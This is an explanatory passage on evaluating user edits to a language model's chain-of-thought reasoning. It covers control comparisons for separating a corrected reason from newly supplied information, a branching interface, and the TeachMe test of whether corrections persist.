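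An edit corrects the reason for an answer if the original answer depended on the edited step and the new answer differs because that step has changed. Otherwise the user has given the model new information, which may be just as useful. Suppose a model answers that a magnet attracts a penny because metals are magnetic. If the user changes the reason to "copper is not magnetic", the answer will probably change. But adding the same sentence to the question might also have changed the answer, even if the model had never used its stated reason.

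A researcher can separate these cases by putting the information from the edit in the question and leaving the reasoning unchanged. If the answer improves as much, editing the step added nothing. The researcher can also make a meaningless edit in the same place to see whether the model only needed another attempt. Interfaces that keep the original reasoning make these comparisons easier. In *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026), an edit opens a new branch, so the user can compare both continuations.

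A researcher has to test whether a correction has lasted by asking new questions that the old reason would lead the model to answer wrongly, without repeating the edit. TeachMe's 26 questions were a test of this kind. The results showed that the system had improved, but the language model inside it had not changed, so deleting the stored facts would have brought back the old mistakes.
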